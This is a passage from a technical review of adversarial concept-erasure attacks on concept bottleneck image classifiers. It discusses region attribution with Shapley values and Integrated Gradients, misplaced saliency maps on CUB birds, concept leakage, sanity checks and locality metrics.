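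Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of sum to explain why linear models have adversarial examples. The limit on each pixel's change doesn't shrink as images get larger, but the combined effect can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes this explanation and argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, whatever the number of pixels. This disagreement about why attacks succeed does not affect how a given change divides among regions. Distance to the boundary does matter in the three-region network, where the clean logit was only 0.4 above the threshold. If the logit had been 5.9, like that of the wren's brown crown, the same attack would have left it at 5.1.

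### When the shares become ambiguous

The division into 25% and 75% is clear because the effects of the two regions simply add up. Consider a second network with the logit

$$\ell=4\max(W,K)-2.2$$

The concept is present if either region is bright enough. Both regions start at 0.6, which gives a logit of 0.2, and the attacker lowers both to 0.5, which gives −0.2. Attacking only one region leaves the logit at 0.2, so an experimenter who attacks one region at a time would conclude that neither matters. After both have been attacked, restoring either one returns the logit to 0.2, and an experimenter who restores them one at a time would conclude that each is responsible for the entire change.

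Shapley values come from the same work on cost sharing as the Shapley-Shubik method in the first section. They average each region's effect on the logit over the possible orders in which the regions change. If the wing changes first, the logit doesn't move, and if it changes second, the logit falls by 0.4, so the wing's value is −0.2. The background gets the same value, so each region has a share of 50%.

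Integrated Gradients does not give a unique attribution here, because the two regions stay equal along the whole line from the clean image to the attacked one, and the maximum has no gradient where its inputs are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the shares add up to the change in the output if the function is differentiable almost everywhere. The maximum meets this condition, but it is not differentiable at any point on this line. The software may assign everything to the wing, everything to the background, or half to each.

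A tiny difference between the regions removes the tie but makes the shares unstable. If the wing starts at 0.601 and ends at 0.501, Integrated Gradients assigns it 100% of the change. If the background is brighter by the same amount instead, it assigns the wing 0%. The wing's Shapley share moves only from 50.5% to 49.5%. The results of the region tests also barely change, so the Shapley shares fit them much better.

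A comparison of four rules shows that Shapley values also lose information. The first row uses the three-region photograph, and the other rows lower the values of both regions from 0.6 to 0.5.

| Logit | Clean | Only wing attacked | Only background attacked | Both attacked | Shapley shares, wing and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2W+6K-4.2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 25%, 75% |
| $4\max(W,K)-2.2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 50%, 50% |
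| $4\min(W,K)-2.2$ | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 50%, 50% |
| $2W+2K-2.2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 50%, 50% |

The last three rules have the same clean and attacked logits and the same shares, but a defender would draw different conclusions from them. Protecting either region is enough to preserve the concept under the maximum, whereas the defender has to protect both under the minimum. The two middle columns show this difference, but a report of "50% wing, 50% background" doesn't.

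With two regions, attacking only the wing gives the same image as restoring the background of a fully attacked one. Attacking and restoring therefore use the same images and differ only in the starting point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for parts inside a network, whose activations researchers overwrite with values from another input. If an output needs both of two parts, corrupting one part at a time finds both, and restoring one at a time finds neither. If either part is enough, restoring finds both and corrupting finds neither. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies language models, uses this difference to classify connections. Connections found only by corruption belong to an "and" relation, those found only by restoration belong to an "or" relation, and those found by both are additive. An experimenter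 could apply the same rule to image regions by running both tests and recording the logits.

The number of combinations doubles with each added region. An 8 by 8 grid has $2^{64}$ mixtures of clean and attacked cells, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample. Unnatural-looking images are a general weakness of region tests, but they are less of a problem here because every mixture is at least as close to the clean photograph as the attacked image is.

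The experimenter also has to define the wing's boundary. CUB marks 15 body parts in each photograph and records whether each is visible, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses these marks to check which image regions models use. But each mark is a single point, so the experimenter must choose an area around it, and a larger area will usually get a larger share.

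### Regional measurements on attacked networks

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that computes concept attribution maps for the same CBM before and after an attack. The closest measurements come from other kinds of network, mostly under attacks on the class prediction.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, ran a restoration test on ordinary classifiers. They divided each attacked image into a grid, removed the perturbation from one cell at a time, and measured how much the true class's logit rose and the attacker's class's logit fell. The test covered 5,000 adversarial images, four attack methods and two networks. Perturbation size predicted a cell's effect less well for the sign-based attack, which changes every pixel, than for the three methods that concentrate their changes. This agrees with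 the three-region example, where equal changes in the difference image have unequal effects. But because the test restores only one cell at a time, it would miss the effect of two cells that follow the minimum rule, where restoring just one has no effect.

They also compared class activation maps, which show the image regions that support a given class, before and after an attack. When an attack caused a badger image to be classified as "computer", the main region for "badger" weakened and the region for "computer" strengthened. It would make sense to try the same comparison for "striped wing" on a CBM, although a change in the map would not by itself identify the pixels that caused it.

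Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attacker needs each region. In the three-region network, an attacker can bring the logit down to 0 by changing both the wing and the background by 0.05. Changing the background alone takes about 0.067, and changing the wing alone takes 0.2. Wang and colleagues computed Shapley values for the size of the required change over an 8 by 8 grid. An attack is impossible when no region may change, so they added a border around the image that the attacker could always change.

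On CUB, attacks that limit the largest pixel change and attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation produced regional costs with an average overlap of 0.68 to 0.73, where 1 means identical. The perturbations themselves overlapped less, at 0.53 to 0.55. This suggests that two quite different difference images can have similar sets of important regions, but the averages are based on just 10 images.

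One of Wang and colleagues' attacks comes close to concept erasure. On a dataset of faces with named attributes, it makes the network predict that a person isn't wearing glasses. In one portrait from this dataset, the perturbation covered the whole image evenly, while the important regions were mostly on the face. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the important regions for "glasses" were around the eyes. The network also isn't a CBM, because it doesn't use these attributes to predict another label.

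They then grouped perturbed pixels that jointly influence the output. The groups did not match visual concepts. For example, one covered a neck, some hair and other areas without a clear meaning. In classifiers trained on ten CUB species, between 63% and 69% of the groups lay mainly on the bird, compared with 79% to 85% after adversarial training. The experimenters had cropped the photographs closely around the birds, which probably raised all these figures. A useful next experiment would test whether adversarial training also moves the effects of concept erasure from the background to the bird.

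*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) computes maps for individual concept words on original and manipulated images, but it uses a separate model trained on images and captions. The maps show how this second model relates a word to parts of the image, and the attacked network may relate them differently. For example, if the second model had the logit $6W+2K-4.2$, its map would attribute 75% of the change to the wing, even if the wing accounted for only 25% in the attacked network. The researchers chose the layer for their maps because its maps looked closest to human vision. That choice may help detect suspicious images, which is the paper's main purpose, but it makes a plausible-looking map weak evidence of which regions even the second model uses.

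### Concepts inside attacked networks

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied how attacks affect the concepts a network represents between the pixels and the output. They used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Unlike CBMs, these networks were not trained to tie any unit to a named concept, so the researchers had to extract concepts from the activations and interpret them afterwards.

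At each position in a layer, a network produces a vector of activations, one for each channel. Mikriukov and colleagues collected these vectors from many images in a matrix $A$ and looked for two smaller matrices with

$$A\approx UM$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction in activation space and serves as a concept. $U$, which they write as $W$, records how strongly each concept appears at each position. Enlarging one concept's values to the size of the photograph gives a concept saliency map. To find the concepts, they mostly used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative entries, so concepts can only add to each other.

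They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes, including taxi, zebra and banana, and altered each photograph to make the networks classify it as each of the other seven classes in turn. Three gradient-based methods produced 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. Two of them, the basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD, change the image in steps that follow the sign of the gradient. The third, called C&W after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Another 400 images carried a visible patch that pushes networks towards predicting "banana".

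The clean and attacked activations became less similar in deeper layers. In the last layers of two networks, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction) fell to nearly 0.2 under BIM and PGD. The attacks also changed the concepts. In attacks meant to make fire trucks be classified as taxis, a concept that the researchers interpreted as "windshield" highlighted different areas after the attack, and BIM produced a new concept that they could not interpret. The importance weight of "cabin bottom" went from −7.61 to −24.97 under BIM and −27.45 under C&W, and the concept moved from first to third place.

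It is difficult to say how much of this the attacks caused. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted one set of concepts from the clean images and another from the attacked images, then paired the most similar ones. Two sets of clean photographs would probably also give somewhat different concepts, but the paper doesn't compare two clean sets. The saliency maps also show positions in a deep layer, where each position gathers information from a large part of the photograph, so a map could change over the windshield because of changes to pixels in the street.

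Their analysis of the perturbation avoids the pairing problem. If $h$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, the attack shifts the activations by

$$\tilde\delta=h(x+\delta)-h(x)$$

In a CBM with $h=g$, this would be the change in the list of concept scores. Mikriukov and colleagues split the shifts into linear components and found that between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components covered half the variance. They conclude that an attack consists of a few meaningful directions. That conclusion seems too strong for some networks, since covering 90% of the variance in ResNet18 under BIM took 58.3% of the components, or about 300 out of 512.

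They also tested what the components do by extracting three from the shifts and adding one at a time to the clean activations. In each case they show, one or two of the three were enough to lower the confidence in the original class and raise it for the target, though more slowly than the full shift. This resembles a region test, but it uses directions in the network's activations instead of parts of the photograph.

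The directions depended mostly on the target class. In ResNet50, attacks towards "taxi" that started from vehicles, animals and fruit shared two large groups of similar directions. If concept erasure worked the same way, removing "striped wing" would push the activations in much the same direction for every bird, even when the pixel changes looked different. But these attacks change the class, while concept erasure keeps it fixed, so the result may not carry over. One could test this by taking many successful erasures of the same concept and computing $\tilde\delta$ for each in a layer before the concept scores.

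## Saliency maps of clean concept predictions

To tell whether an attack moved a saliency map, one needs the map for the unaltered photograph. If the map for "brown crown" lies on the bird's belly after an attack, it may have been there before. Researchers have examined such clean maps since 2021, mostly on CUB, and have often found them away from the part the concept names.

### Wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on CUB birds and knee X-rays. For the birds, they chose training photographs where a joint and an independent model had both predicted the displayed concepts correctly. They then used plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to compute saliency maps from single concepts to pixels.

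For the wing pattern, Margeloiu and colleagues drew an Integrated Gradients map for each of "solid", "spotted" and "striped", and a fourth that averaged the three. The baseline was an image of random noise. In both models the maps covered the whole bird rather than just the wing. For leg colour, none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model, and the maps for bill shape also fell mostly outside the bill. The evidence is a handful of pictures, with no measurement over the test set. Margeloiu and colleagues add that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

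The independent model's maps were no better, even though training never penalises its $g$ for a wrong species. The likely reason is that CUB's concept labels are the same for every image of a species, so training on them rewards recognising the species, even in a network that never sees a species label.

### Information about the label in a concept score

The training methods did differ in how much information about the label the scores contained. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee X-ray models with one concept each, so $f$ had to predict the arthritis grade from a single number. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, with the range over the ten concepts.

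| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did much better with one score than the oracle did with the true value, and almost as well as it did with all ten scores. It hardly mattered which concept the score was supposed to represent. The score must have contained a lot of information about the grade that was not part of the concept, which researchers call *leakage*.

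*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. If $C_j$ is the true concept, $\hat C_j$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the label, task leakage means that

$$I(\hat C_j;Y)>I(C_j;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Inter-concept leakage is the corresponding excess of information about other concepts. Take a CUB concept that one species in ten has. Its true label reveals about 0.47 bits about the species, whereas it takes about 7.6 bits to identify one species out of 200. A score can reveal more, because $f$ can also use differences on the same side of 0.5, as in the attack by Opsahl and Antun. It could tell wrens with a "brown crown" score of 0.91 from sparrows with 0.97. The score is then no longer just the probability that the concept is present, as *Measuring Leakage in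 Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out.

Accurate concepts can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raised its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't make the predictions worse, so it is easy to overlook. A low leakage value can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a task leakage of only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

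*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one suggested remedy, the hard CBM, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. Rounding seems to help only partly. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, classifiers given the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph identified the species in at most 37.5% of cases. A linear classifier given a joint CBM's scores reached 57.2%, and still 52.1% when the scores were rounded. Some of this gap may be harmless, since a network can pick up gradual differences that a single crowdworker's yes or no leaves out.

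Leakage and misplaced maps are separate problems, because leakage concerns the information a score contains and a map shows which pixels influence that score. For example, a score for "brown crown" could vary with the crown's exact shade, and so carry extra information about the species, even if its map highlights only the crown.

### From the label to the concepts to the pixels

Furby and colleagues used LRP to trace relevance from the species back to the concepts and from each concept back to the pixels. They trained an independent model, a sequential model and two joint models, one with a sigmoid between $g$ and $f$ and one without.

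The relevance assigned to concepts for each species prediction looked sensible in the independent model and in the joint model with a sigmoid, where almost all of it went to concepts the model had scored as present. The other two models often gave positive relevance to absent concepts and negative relevance to present ones. Furby and colleagues leave the reason open.

The step from concepts to pixels looked much worse. Relevance usually covered the entire bird, and strong positive or negative values appeared most often at the eye. In the photograph of the Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were similar, although the concepts name different body parts. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that the network predicts several concepts from the same features.

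In some examples, positive and negative areas swapped places between a present and an absent concept. LRP divides the concept's logit among the pixels, and this logit is negative for an absent concept, so the whole map tends to change sign even if the same pixels matter for both.

Two of their other examples are more informative. A model correctly scored "bill shorter than head" as present for a Le Conte's sparrow whose bill was not visible in the photograph. It must have relied on something else, such as the species or how common short bills are in the training data, and this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting any map. In a photograph of an elegant tern, the map for "dagger-shaped bill" fell on the bill, but so did the maps for some other concepts. One therefore needs to compare a well-placed map with the maps of other concepts for the same photograph.

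Furby and colleagues measured the misplacement as the distance between the strongest point of each map and the point that CUB marks for the named part. The average distance for LRP was around 100 pixels, in photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. It was about the same for plain gradients and about a third larger for Integrated Gradients. They did not report a value for chance. For comparison, a randomly chosen pixel is on average about 114 pixels from the centre of such a photograph and about 156 pixels from another randomly chosen pixel. By this standard, the maps contained little information about where the parts were.

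Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced a benchmark that tests whether a concept's saliency map highlights the part the concept names. They draw a box of fixed size around the strongest point of the map and check whether the named part lies inside it. They average the results over all images that have the concept, then over all concepts. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, most concepts of standard CBMs failed this test across eight kinds of network. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports similar problems in CBMs that need no concept labels and presents a model trained to avoid them.

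### Playing cards and chest X-rays

All these bird models learned from labels that don't describe the individual photograph. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that such labels led the models to use the wrong pixels, and that an ordinary CBM would use the right ones with better training data. They tested this with artificial images of three playing cards on a random background. Each concept is one card, such as "four of clubs", and the class label is the three-card poker hand.

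Furby and colleagues made three versions of a playing-card dataset, with 10,000 images each. In "random cards", any of the 52 cards can appear together. In "poker cards", the hands are equally frequent, so some combinations come up more often. "Class-level poker cards" imitates CUB by giving each of six hands a fixed list of three cards. For comparison, they also trained a network of the same design on "poker cards" without concept labels. They then measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card that the concept names.

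| Training images | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the named card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | mostly 70–80% |
| Poker cards | 99.91% | mostly 70–80% |
| Class-level poker cards | 99.99% | low for most concepts |
| Poker cards, no concept labels | 50.25% | about 30–40% |

A map that spread relevance evenly over the three cards would put a third on each, so the values for random and poker cards are clearly better than chance. The class-level models had the highest accuracy, but their maps were mostly misplaced, so even near-perfect concept scores don't establish locality.

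The reason is that the two and the four of hearts occur only in the straight flush, so they always appear together. A network can therefore predict the four by detecting the two, without making an error on any training image. (The paper says the same of the three of hearts, but its list of hands also includes that card in the straight.) The four of clubs, however, appears with the four of diamonds and the four of spades in one hand and with the three of hearts and the five of diamonds in another. No other card is present in exactly the same images, so the card itself is the simplest cue, and its map was in the right place. The five of clubs also had a high share, but this was misleading, because the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts fell on the five of clubs as well.

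Furby and colleagues also tested whether a concept's score predicts other concepts better or worse than its true label does. On their scale from 0 (no difference) to 1, the average was 0.19 for poker cards, 0.21 for random cards and 0.26 for class-level cards, which is not a large gap. The four of clubs shows that a concept can leak information about other concepts even when its saliency map is well placed, since its score accurately predicted whether the six and the nine of diamonds were present, although neither ever appears with it.

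The results on real images were less convincing. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings as concepts, including fractures and fluid in the lungs. They also created class-level versions in which the same three, four or five findings were always present together. The maps for different findings in the same X-ray looked nearly identical with those versions, but differed with the original labels, where some fell inside the areas that two radiologists had outlined.

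Even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive relevance was inside the outlined area, and for some findings, such as lung opacity, the class-level models did better. Furby and colleagues explain this as a side effect of using the same pixels for every finding, since those pixels are bound to be in the right place for some of them. They left out negative relevance because its shares were almost the same as those of positive relevance. We can't tell how good a share is without knowing the size of the area, since a uniform map would put 30% of its relevance into an area that covers 30% of the image.

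The experiments show that an ordinary CBM can learn to use the right pixels when the images are simple, the labels are accurate and the concepts occur in many combinations. It remains unclear how much of the problem better labels would solve for X-rays, where concept accuracy was only about 75%.

### Randomisation tests

A misplaced map can have at least three causes. The network may use pixels outside the named part. The attribution method may reflect the network's computation inaccurately. Or the network may have moved information from the named part to another position in its internal layers, so that a map of those layers highlights the wrong place.

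Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two tests for the attribution method. A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

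Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it produced almost the same map with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. This affects the chest X-ray finding, because the maps in the main part of the paper by Furby and colleagues use Guided Grad-CAM. Their appendix repeats the comparison with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and the class-level maps are again much alike, so the finding doesn't depend on Guided Grad-CAM.

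Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after the experimenters randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and the correlation between the original and new maps dropped to about zero when signs were taken into account. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the image itself remains visible in the maps from both methods, as Smilkov and colleagues had warned for gradient times input.

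This weakens the evidence from the wing-pattern maps by Margeloiu and colleagues. An Integrated Gradients map that covers the whole bird might look much the same for a network with random weights, though their noise baseline may have reduced the effect. The leg-colour maps are stronger evidence because plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both changed considerably in the tests, also missed the leg.

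Later work has made the tests harder to interpret. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) examines several methods that modify the backward pass, including the LRP rule that Furby and colleagues used for the first seven convolutional layers of their bird models. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose output always has the same pattern and varies only in strength. This could partly explain why the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike, although neither paper makes the connection. It is probably not the full explanation, because the playing-card models used the same rule in their first four convolutional layers, and their maps for different cards highlighted different cards.

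*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why maps from such methods can agree with tests that hide parts of the image, yet change little when the weights are randomized. A failed test is therefore a reason for caution, but doesn't prove that every map from the method is wrong. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but doesn't show that it is correct.

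For a CBM, one could adapt the test by randomising only the last weights that produce "brown crown". If the map barely changed, it would reflect the bird or the network in general rather than this concept.

### Mixed information and borrowed cues

Grad-CAM maps are the most exposed to the problem of mixed information. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in the last convolutional layer, the map is

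$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

where $s$ is the concept's score and $Z$ the number of positions. The software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph, as if each position described only the pixels underneath it. But as with the concept maps by Mikriukov and colleagues, a position in a deep layer can reflect distant pixels, so the map may highlight the belly even though the score depends on the crown. Methods that go all the way back to the pixels avoid this particular mistake.

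Huang and colleagues suspect a related cause. An ordinary CBM averages the last layer over all positions before it scores the concepts, so every concept has access to every region. Their opening example is a bird whose Grad-CAM map for "grey forehead" lies on its underside. Mixed information could explain the map, but when they removed the head from the photograph, the score only fell from 86.4% to 82.7%, a change of about 0.3 in the logit. If the underside had merely held information from the forehead, the score should have dropped much further. For this bird, then, the network apparently did use other pixels. (Region tests like this one exist for many concepts, for instance in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024).)

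The best evidence on this point comes from a model that needs no attribution method. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* describes a network that computes each concept score from the single patch of 33 by 33 pixels that best matches the concept. The location behind each score is therefore known exactly, and information from outside the patch can't enter it. The researchers checked how often the patch was within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box from the named part. They counted only cases where the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept correctly.

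With class-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is very distinctive for a species. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. This supports the view that class-level labels cause much of the problem, but labelling each photograph did not solve it, since the patch was close to the named part in only 8% of cases for the tail and 4% for the legs.

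Highlighting on the head is also consistent with the eyes that Furby and colleagues saw in their LRP maps. The eyes alone would be weak evidence, since many methods highlight small, high-contrast spots. This objection does not apply to the patches.

Ordinary networks have even more opportunity to borrow cues. In the same audit, a linear classifier recovered the species from the concept scores with 72% accuracy when the scores came from a network that could combine information from the whole photograph, and with 43% when they came from a network that had only the patches. The two networks also differ in other ways, so distance may not explain the whole gap. Adding the penalty for a wrong species to the patch network's training raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

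### Reading a map made after an attack

On CUB, the clean map usually misses the part that the concept names, so a map that misses the crown in an attacked photograph is not a sign of an attack. The attacked map has to be compared with the clean map for the same photograph and concept, and what the comparison can show depends on why the clean map was misplaced.

If $g$ scores "brown crown" from the eye, the attacker has to change whatever $g$ uses there. A correct map of the attack's effect would then highlight the eye, and a defender who protected only the crown would achieve little. Treating the misplaced map as an error and correcting it by hand, for example by drawing the circle around the crown, would be a mistake.

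If the attribution method mainly reproduces the image, the clean and attacked maps will look the same because the photographs look the same. An unchanged map would then not show whether the concept prediction still relies on the same evidence. With Grad-CAM, pixels that the attacker changed on the crown can also shift the map over the belly.

If dozens of concepts share the head as a cue, a change there should affect many scores at once. An attacker who erases only "brown crown" has to exploit small differences in how the network scores these concepts, and maps that look alike for all of them can't show those differences. It would help to calculate each region's share of the change for a second concept that the attack left alone, such as "pointed wings", and see where the two differ.

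It would be better to study attacks on the playing card images before attacks on the bird images. In the clean saliency maps for the cards, most of the relevance is on the named card, so if that share fell to a third after an attacker erased the concept "four of clubs", the attack would be the obvious explanation.

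## Tests that change or hide image regions

When a saliency map does not highlight the part that a concept names, the error may come from either the network or the attribution method. Region tests avoid this ambiguity. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, defines several metrics based on such tests and applies them to images of simple shapes, birds and everyday objects.

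### Metrics for locality

For each concept $j$, Raman and colleagues define a local region $R_j$, the smallest set of pixels that is enough to tell whether the concept is present. For "brown crown", this would be the crown. *Locality leakage* is the largest change in the score that one can cause without touching this region, averaged over all $k$ concepts:

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'\,=\,x\text{ on }R_j}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

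Locality leakage is largely unrelated to the information leakage in the previous section, despite the similar name. A standard measure of how much a concept score reveals about other concepts stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 in networks of every depth, while locality leakage varied widely.

*Locality intervention* compares the image only with other images $x'$ from the dataset $X$ in which the concept has the same true value:

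$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'\in X,\;c'_j=c_j}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

*Locality masking* paints over a region with one colour. Let $M_j(x)$ be the image with region $R_j$ painted over, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with $R_j$. The relevant and irrelevant versions are

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(M_j(x))-g_j(x)\big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big|g_j(M_i(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

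If a model respects locality, relevant masks should change its scores a lot and irrelevant masks should barely change them.

### The metrics on the three-region network

The network from the section on tracing an erased concept computes the logit for "striped wing" as $2W+6K-4.2$. With a wing brightness of $W=0.8$ and a background brightness of $K=0.5$, the score is 0.60. Suppose the model's only other concept is "hooked bill", whose region is the beak. The table shows each metric's value for "striped wing" alone.

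| Metric | Change | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, any brightness from 0 to 1 | Background to 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Leakage, changes of at most 0.1 | Background to 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intervention | Another striped wing, with $W=0.8$ and $K=0.9$ | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Relevant masking | Wing to 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Irrelevant masking | Beak to 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The background has three times the weight of the wing, but the masking results look perfect because no concept names the background and the experimenter therefore never hides it. On CUB, the masks cover some background around each body part but leave the rest of the scene visible.

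Locality intervention has a different weakness because it compares whole photographs without keeping the wing the same. If the other bird's stripes were also clearer, part of the difference would come from the wing itself. A network that scored "striped wing" at 0.99 for every striped species, using only the head, would get a value near zero, so the metric measures consistency more than locality.

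The formula for locality leakage lets $x'$ take any real values, even ones that no image can contain. A second network, with the logit $6W+2K-5.4$, also gives the photograph a score of 0.60 but relies mainly on the wing. With unlimited values, the background can push either network's score down to almost 0, so both have a leakage of 0.60. If brightness is limited to between 0 and 1, the leakage is 0.53 for the first network and 0.24 for the second.

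### Triangles and squares

To measure leakage, Raman and colleagues made images with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. Each position has two concepts, "is triangle" and "is square". The shapes at different positions are independent, so a network can't infer one shape from another.

Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all predicted every concept correctly, but their leakage was still at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks. A leakage of 1 means that every concept score can be completely reversed without changing the shape it describes.

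Raman and colleagues found that deeper networks generally had more leakage, even when they kept either the number of parameters or the receptive field (the part of the image that can influence a single unit) constant. But the pattern didn't hold for fully connected networks, where leakage with 15 units per layer was 0.97 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.74 for three. Results for some designs also varied greatly between training runs. The researchers' advice to use smaller models therefore has limited support.

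Changes to the training did not eliminate leakage either. Networks trained for 30 or more epochs reached perfect accuracy, but their leakage was at least 0.9. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. Adversarial training left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9 and increased it in the shallower networks.

Even networks with no shortcut to learn have a lot of leakage, probably because the training images contain only triangles and squares. The training loss therefore never penalises a network for its response to strange patterns at other positions, and the search for $x'$ finds those patterns.

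### A route for an attacker

Raman and colleagues compute locality leakage with projected gradient descent, which many attackers also use, but they keep the local region fixed. Each image they find is therefore an example of an attack that works without changing the named part. In the three-region network, darkening the background by 0.1 erases the concept "striped wing", so a defence that protected only the wing would fail. This evidence doesn't depend on a saliency map, so the doubts about attribution methods don't apply to it.

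The leakage metric still doesn't closely match concept erasure as Sinha and colleagues define it. Their attack must keep the predicted label fixed and limit the change to each pixel, but the metric requires neither. It also doesn't record whether a concept's score crosses 0.5. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as 0.40, even though the concept stays on the list of predicted concepts.

Raman and colleagues partly address the size of the changes with a variant that penalises distance from the original image. A stronger penalty lowered leakage, but they still found less-altered images with values near 1. They don't report these changes in pixel values, so we can't compare them with a bound such as 8/255. They also report leakage only for the synthetic images. It would be useful to repeat concept erasure on CUB with changes confined to pixels outside the named part, and again with changes confined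 to the part.

Even then, the result would only show what an attacker could do. Suppose an attacker lowers both the wing and the background by 0.1 in the second network, $6W+2K-5.4$. The wing causes 75% of the drop in the logit. Lowering the background alone by slightly more than 0.2 would also have erased the concept, but the background was not the main cause in this attack. Finding the cause requires restoring regions of the attacked image or dividing the change in the logit among them.

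The region an attack must change can also depend on whether it adds or removes a concept. The patch network in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* takes each concept score from the best-matching patch. An attacker could add "brown crown" by creating a better match anywhere in the picture, even in the sky. To remove the concept, the attacker must change the best-matching patch, since changes elsewhere can't lower the maximum. If the best match for a wing concept is on the head, an attacker can remove that concept without changing the wing.

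### More varied training images

Raman and colleagues also tested whether training on more combinations of concepts improves locality. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the available combinations, and locality intervention fell as the share rose. At 50%, it was 0.06 for the images with eight shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO (photographs of everyday scenes).

However, removing combinations also removes their images, so the models trained on fewer combinations also had less data. On CUB with class-level labels, each species has a single list of concepts, so removing half of the combinations removes roughly half of the species. The improvement may simply come from training on more species.

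They offer a theorem to explain why correlated concepts cause trouble. Suppose that a model already knows certain concepts perfectly. For $s$ of their values, each occurs with probability at least $\beta$ and, when it occurs, implies a particular value of concept $j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem states that some predictor can then infer concept $j$ from the known concepts alone, with an error of at most

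$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

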